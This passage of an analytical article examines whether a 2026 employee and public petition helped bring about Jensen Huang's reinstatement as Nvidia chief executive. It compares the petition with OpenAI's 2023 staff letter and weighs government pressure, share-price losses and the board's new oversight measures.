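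Signers who mainly wanted an explanation had more legal recourse. A stockholder of a Delaware corporation who has a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement, can demand to inspect certain company records, including board minutes. The stockholder needs some credible evidence that something went wrong, and the company can insist on confidentiality and withhold legal advice. So an inspection would not have produced the public explanation the organizers wanted. But even one stockholder with a modest holding could have made a demand, and Nvidia would have had to respond or risk a lawsuit, whereas it could ignore the petition without legal consequences.

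### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

Gioino reported that some people in Silicon Valley wanted a "Sam Altman-style resurrection" for Huang. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, the company's chief executive, on 17 November 2023. On 20 November employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and that Altman return, and 738 of about 770 employees (96%) eventually signed it. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

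That letter had no more legal force than the Nvidia petition, but its signers warned that they might resign and join a new group at Microsoft. Microsoft had already hired Altman and, they said, had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. If the directors refused, they risked running a company with almost no staff while Microsoft employed the people who had built OpenAI's products.

Some of the OpenAI signers may have been bluffing, but the directors couldn't count on that. If only one signer in five had left, OpenAI would have lost about 148 people, or 19% of its staff. Nvidia would have had to lose roughly 8,000 people to match that proportion, which is more than nine in ten of the 8,800 or so who had signed the petition as current employees, assuming all of them were real.

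The "Stand with Jensen" organizers asked for Huang's return and an explanation, but they never threatened resignations or any other consequence if the board refused. Nvidia's directors had to guess whether disappointed signers would resign, work less hard or soon forget about it. If 5% of the 8,800 employees who signed had resigned, Nvidia would have lost 440 people, about 1% of its workforce of 42,000. The company could have survived that, though it could still have hurt if those employees were hard to replace. The 5% is only an illustration, but without a stated threat the directors had little reason to assume a much higher figure.

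The other 180,000 or so signatures added less pressure than might be expected from their number. Members of the public didn't work for Nvidia, so they couldn't threaten to resign. Shareholders could sell, but the share price was rising. Customers could in theory have bought from other companies, but Nvidia dominated the market.

A nearly unanimous letter is also much harder to dismiss as the view of a noisy minority. Only about 30 people at OpenAI had not signed, so the directors hardly needed to wonder what the silent employees thought, whereas around four-fifths of Nvidia's staff had not signed, even by the campaign's own numbers. OpenAI's signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive three days earlier, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in dismissing Altman. Nvidia's interim chief executive, by contrast, was telling investors that it was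 business as usual.

The comparison is limited because Microsoft and other investors were also pressing OpenAI's board, so the letter may not have been decisive by itself. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, since they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and some may have signed because everyone around them had. The money made their threat to leave more believable, because staff who expected to lose a fortune if the company fell apart had good reason to follow Altman, but none of these factors made the letter better evidence that he deserved his job.

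Nvidia's employees had no comparable place to go. Musk had said it would be an honor to hire Huang but had not publicly offered jobs to Nvidia's engineers, and Huang told the board he wanted his old company back.

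## Did the petition help bring about Huang's return on 23 November?

Nvidia announced on Monday 23 November that Huang was returning immediately as president, chief executive and a director. Six days earlier, Harvey Jones had told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back. The petition, whose main request was Huang's reinstatement, had been online for about ten days.

### What Nvidia announced

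The directors voted unanimously, according to Nvidia, and gave two reasons. They were satisfied with Huang's candor and his ability to lead the company after "a series of discussions and meetings" with him. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

The directors mentioned neither the petition nor the code of conduct, although Jones had said on 17 November that Huang's behavior was inconsistent with the code. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, noticed that they also left out the affairs. An assurance about national security doesn't address a complaint about relationships with employees, and being satisfied with Huang's candor addresses it only in part. The stated grounds explain why the directors thought it was safe to reinstate him,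 but not why his conduct no longer ruled him out.

Huang thanked Nvidia's staff, its investors, other industry figures and its business partners for their "extraordinary support". These were again much the same groups the organizers claimed to represent, and he may well have had the signers in mind. But his thanks are weak evidence of what persuaded the directors, because he did not thank President Trump or anyone else in the government, whose role in his return is the best documented.

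The board's silence about the petition isn't strong evidence either, because directors who had given in to a petition would have had good reason not to admit it.

### The weekend of 21 and 22 November

The directors seem to have voted the day before the announcement. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the vote on Sunday evening. *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (Raw Story, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the directors had decided that afternoon and that the plan came together in "mere hours". Both could be right if the directors agreed informally before they voted. But "mere hours" doesn't fit easily with Nvidia's "series of discussions and meetings", unless most of those took place earlier in the week.

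The fullest account of the government's part comes from The New York Times, as relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang after returning from China at the end of the week. Vance spoke to Huang privately over the weekend. He also worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat, and a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Trump told the newspaper that he had first checked with the attorney general, Todd Blanche, and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, because he didn't want anyone to be indicted afterwards.

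Raw Story, summarizing the same reporting, adds that Trump's national security agencies had concerns. The directors were therefore relying on politicians who wanted Huang back. Mollman notes in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia did not name the officials or describe the information behind their assurances.

Trump also pressed the board in public. On Sunday he wrote on Truth Social that reinstating Huang would be "the best thing for the Company" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). On Monday he told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors, adding, "I convinced them." Semafor reported that he had dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump would not say whether he had, but said he was "represented" there (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen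 Huang*).

Trump had reasons to exaggerate. He had backed Huang in public and could take credit for the stock market's recovery. He also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, although the White House says outside managers run his portfolio without his direction.

But others support much of his account. Anonymous sources described the talks to several newspapers, and Nvidia acknowledged the government's input, though it did not confirm that Trump changed the directors' minds. They may have already wanted to reinstate Huang, and Trump may have removed the last obstacle.

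Trump also did not need to threaten anyone. His administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and was investigating Megaspeed, so any director could see the advantage of agreeing with him. In The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026), Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, described the administration's "penchant for interfering directly with corporate management decisions". *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) groups the episode with the administration's involvement in Intel and U.S. Steel, which one expert called "chaotic state capitalism".

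### What changed between the refusal and the return

The board refused on 17 November and agreed on 22 November, so a good explanation should point to something that changed in those five days, or to a pressure that needed time to work. The main candidates compare like this:

| Possible cause | Around 17 November | By 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| The petition | More than 190,000 signatures | Close to 200,000 |
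| Signers who called themselves employees | About 8,800 | Perhaps 10,000 |
| Share price | Rising after strong results | Down almost 33% since Huang admitted the affair |
| The government | Trump "would certainly not mind" a return, while his Treasury secretary wanted a clear-out of Nvidia's management | Trump, Vance and two cabinet secretaries were working for his return and offering assurances |
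| The search for a successor | Under way | Some candidates had withdrawn |

After the directors refused to reinstate Huang, the petition grew by about 5%, from 190,000 signatures to 200,000. The extra signatures seem unlikely to have changed the directors' minds. The share price and the government's position changed far more than the petition did.

Within the government, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, changed his position especially sharply. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) lists him, Vance and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, among the advisers who helped persuade the board. Only a week earlier, Bessent had been calling for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia.

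### The share price

Dotson puts the fall at almost 33% and the rise on Huang's return at about 29%. Other reporters gave higher figures for the rise, probably because they checked at different times. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports a rise of 29% just before the market opened and 34% around midday, while *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (The Business Times, 2026) reports 36%.

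These percentages do not nearly cancel out, because the rise started from a much lower price. Shares worth $100 before the fall would have been worth about $67 after it and $86 after a 29% rise:

$$100 \times (1 - 0.33) \times (1 + 0.29) \approx 86$$

Even a 36% rise would have brought them back only to about $91, and on Tuesday the shares gave up some of their gains.

The timing of the sell-off fits the board's change of mind. Nvidia's shares had risen after the earnings call, which suggested that investors would accept Huang's absence. A steep sell-off followed, and by Friday 20 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. The directors had a duty to stockholders and could not dismiss losses on that scale as temporary. Trump told CNBC that the fall had made the directors "a lot easier to convince" than they had been a week and a half before, which also suggests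 he had tried earlier and failed.

Huang's absence was probably not the only reason for the fall. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told Dotson that the absence had added uncertainty "during an already volatile period for the industry". The directors could not have known how much of the loss they would recover by reinstating him.

The rise in the share price on Monday came too late to influence Sunday's vote, though the directors may have expected it. It is also an imprecise measure of Huang's value, because investors learned of his return on the same morning as other good news. The search for a chief executive was over, and the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him.

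### Investors, customers and suppliers

Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc relays. They included Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick and Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood. Stanciuc also names the investors Gavin Baker, Brad Gerstner and Marc Andreessen. One ally arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance.

That call is the clearest known link between Huang's supporters and the White House, and it could have happened without the petition. Kalanick and Baker had also signed the letter, but they could reach powerful people directly, and their phone calls probably had more influence than their signatures.

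Many investors also wanted Huang back, judging by the share price. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice". In *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, Kahl (2026) made the same point as a criticism of the directors, asking how they had let the company become so identified with its founder that they seemed to have no credible alternative. Both go a little too far, because the board could have kept Colette Kress in place and waited, although waiting became more expensive each day as the share price fell.

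Customers probably added some pressure. Elon Musk, whose companies buy many Nvidia chips, had signed the petition and also lobbied for Huang. There is less evidence of pressure from suppliers, whom Kress had described as fully behind the company.

### Employees

Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from Trump, investors and employees. Outsiders knew about the employees' pressure largely through the petition and the post in Nvidia's internal suggestion box. If employees did help change the board's mind, the petition may have contributed.

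The campaign's employee count seems to have kept growing after the refusal. On 20 November, Hindustan Times ran the headline *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026). The quotation marks around "employees" are wise if the number came from the campaign's unverified counter. Ten thousand would be about 24% of Nvidia's staff.

According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Raw Story, the directors settled on Huang's return without consulting Kress or other senior executives. That is a good reason to doubt that the mood of the staff decided the matter. Those executives knew better than any director which teams were unhappy and who might leave, so directors who were mainly worried about losing engineers would probably have asked them. The board may have left Kress out because her own job was at stake, but that doesn't explain why it left out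 the others.

### Why the order of events is not enough

The timing of the petition is not enough to show that it helped bring about Huang's return. The petition came before the return, but it also came before the refusal of 17 November, so the same reasoning would make it a cause of the refusal.

The petition mattered only if the board would have acted differently, or later, without it. The closest thing to a test is the days around 17 November, when the directors refused to reinstate Huang. The petition was already huge, the share price was steady or rising, and Trump had not yet made his decisive push. The test is imperfect because pressure can take time to have an effect, but it is better evidence than the order of events alone.

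Huang's popularity among people who work in technology also led to both the petition and the private lobbying. His admirers would have signed letters and called politicians even if neither activity had influenced the other. On Friday 20 November Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had "never known the tech world to be more unanimous about anything". He was exaggerating, but Huang clearly had enough support to produce both a petition and a lobbying campaign.

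Trump began working for Huang's return almost immediately after the resignation, according to Madhani and Rugaber, and Huang's allies began the same day. The petition seems to have gone online a day later, so it did not set off either effort, though it could have encouraged people to continue.

Reporters' accounts of the final weekend give the petition little or no role. Madhani and Rugaber mention it in passing, as something the board had resisted. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* acknowledges that shareholders, thousands of employees and well-known technology figures had called for Huang's return, but concludes that Trump "set the stage" for it.

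Their sources may have skewed the coverage. White House officials and Huang's well-connected friends talk to reporters and like to be credited with a success, while the petition's anonymous organizers had no comparable access. No director has publicly explained the vote in any detail, so outsiders would not know if a director remembered the signatures as one of the things that made the refusal hard to sustain.

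### How the petition might have helped indirectly

The petition's most plausible indirect effect was on Huang, who had cited the calls for his return when he offered to come back. The petition was the most visible of those calls, and it may have given him the confidence to make a public offer so soon after a humiliating resignation. The directors could not have reinstated him if he had not wanted to return. But he had fought hard to keep his job, so he would probably have wanted it back without the petition.

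The petition could also have made the job less attractive to Huang's possible successors. Some candidates had dropped out of the search by the time the board reversed its decision. An outsider would hesitate to join a company where famous customers and, apparently, thousands of employees had asked for the previous chief executive back. But the president's support for Huang would have been at least as discouraging, and the candidates' reasons for withdrawing are not public.

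The petition may also have helped through investors. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Petition to Reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026), many prominent signers had an interest in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Huang had become a leading defender of such models in Washington. The signers included senior people at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. In private talks with politicians, investors like these could cite the petition as evidence that support went well beyond their own circle. Nobody has reported that Vance, a former venture capitalist, heard this argument, though he plausibly did.

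Finally, for ten days the petition let journalists write that well over 100,000 people wanted Huang back. This kept his possible return in the news and made the board look isolated, which probably had some effect on the atmosphere in which the directors met.

The 190,000 signatures could have influenced a candidate, a politician or a journalist even if many were false, but these routes are only possibilities. The best-supported explanation for Huang's return is that the sell-off gave the directors a strong reason to change course and the government gave them the assurance they needed to do it. He would probably have returned without the petition.

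### How the outcome compares with the three requests

By late November the organizers had most of what they had asked for, although they did not get much of the openness:

| Request in the letter | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bring Huang back while an independent investigation establishes the facts | The board reinstated him and said the investigation would continue | Met |
| Disclose the investigation's scope, independence and expected timeline, and let Huang respond before a final decision | Nvidia restated the subject and the independent oversight but gave no timeline; Huang met the directors before they voted | Partly met |
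| Explain the board's concerns publicly, with the evidence | Jones cited Huang's personal behavior in general terms; the board published no evidence | Partly met |

The board granted the request for reinstatement in full, and the published terms did not bar Huang from working on sales to China or export policy.

"Partly met" is a fair description of the request about process. Huang had a hearing of sorts before the vote to reinstate him, but the organizers had complained about how he was treated before he resigned, which a later meeting could not change. The scope of the investigation also remained uncertain. Nvidia described an inquiry into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted Huang, while Trump urged the company to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of whether it had complied with export controls. Those sound like different inquiries, and Nvidia did not say whether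 anyone was looking into Huang's relationships with employees.

Calling the request for an explanation "partly met" is generous. By 23 November the directors had two decisions to explain and had published no evidence for either, though Jones's remark on 17 November was better than nothing.

The organizers had asked for "due process, not mob justice". The board reinstated Huang hurriedly, after private calls from the White House and before the investigators had finished. The organizers had always wanted him back during the investigation, so the timing was consistent with their request, but the board's procedure was no more open than when it accepted his resignation.

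### The new oversight measures

Nvidia promised that the independent investigation would "proceed to conclusion" and that Huang would cooperate. It also described the National Security and Export Control Committee, which the board had created on 17 November. The committee consists only of independent directors and oversees trade compliance and national security risks. It was hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would bring in specialist advisers.

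The company also began searching for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board committee responsible for corporate governance. This reporting line matters because a compliance officer who depended on Huang for pay and promotion would find it hard to investigate him. Jones stayed on as chair, so Huang does not lead both the company and the board.

The petition's organizers had not asked for a new committee or a compliance officer. Both fit the concerns of regulators and members of Congress much better than those of the signers, and the board had created the committee while it was still refusing to reinstate Huang. Both measures are sensible, but they depend on directors who are willing to stand up to him. Kathleen Day, who lectures on corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, thought the current directors were unwilling to do so. In *Nvidia board joins Jensen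 Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), she called it "crazy" to give in to pressure to bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and said shareholders should demand a new board.

The independent directors have also made their own investigation more awkward. They joined the rest of the board in voting to reinstate Huang, and Jones said on the board's behalf that it had "every confidence" in him. The board had made a similar mistake on 8 November, when it vouched for Huang on the day it announced the investigation. If Joon Kim, the lawyer leading the investigation, now finds something damaging, the directors will have to admit that they trusted Huang too soon both times.

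### From the return to early December

After his return, Huang told staff he was "terribly sorry", but the argument soon shifted from him to the directors. Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal had damaged the board's credibility and cast doubt on its willingness to enforce the company's own rules (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*).

Congress also still wanted to question Huang. He had agreed before his return to testify, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inquisitr, and hearings were due in the week of 30 November. Nvidia's annual developer conference in Washington was due the same week, so his first major appearance as the reinstated chief executive was likely to be there.

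The legal risks also outlasted the campaign. When Huang returned, the federal investigations into Nvidia's disclosures and into Megaspeed were still open. The administration had assured the directors about what it knew in November, but it could not rule out what Kim or the federal investigators might find later.
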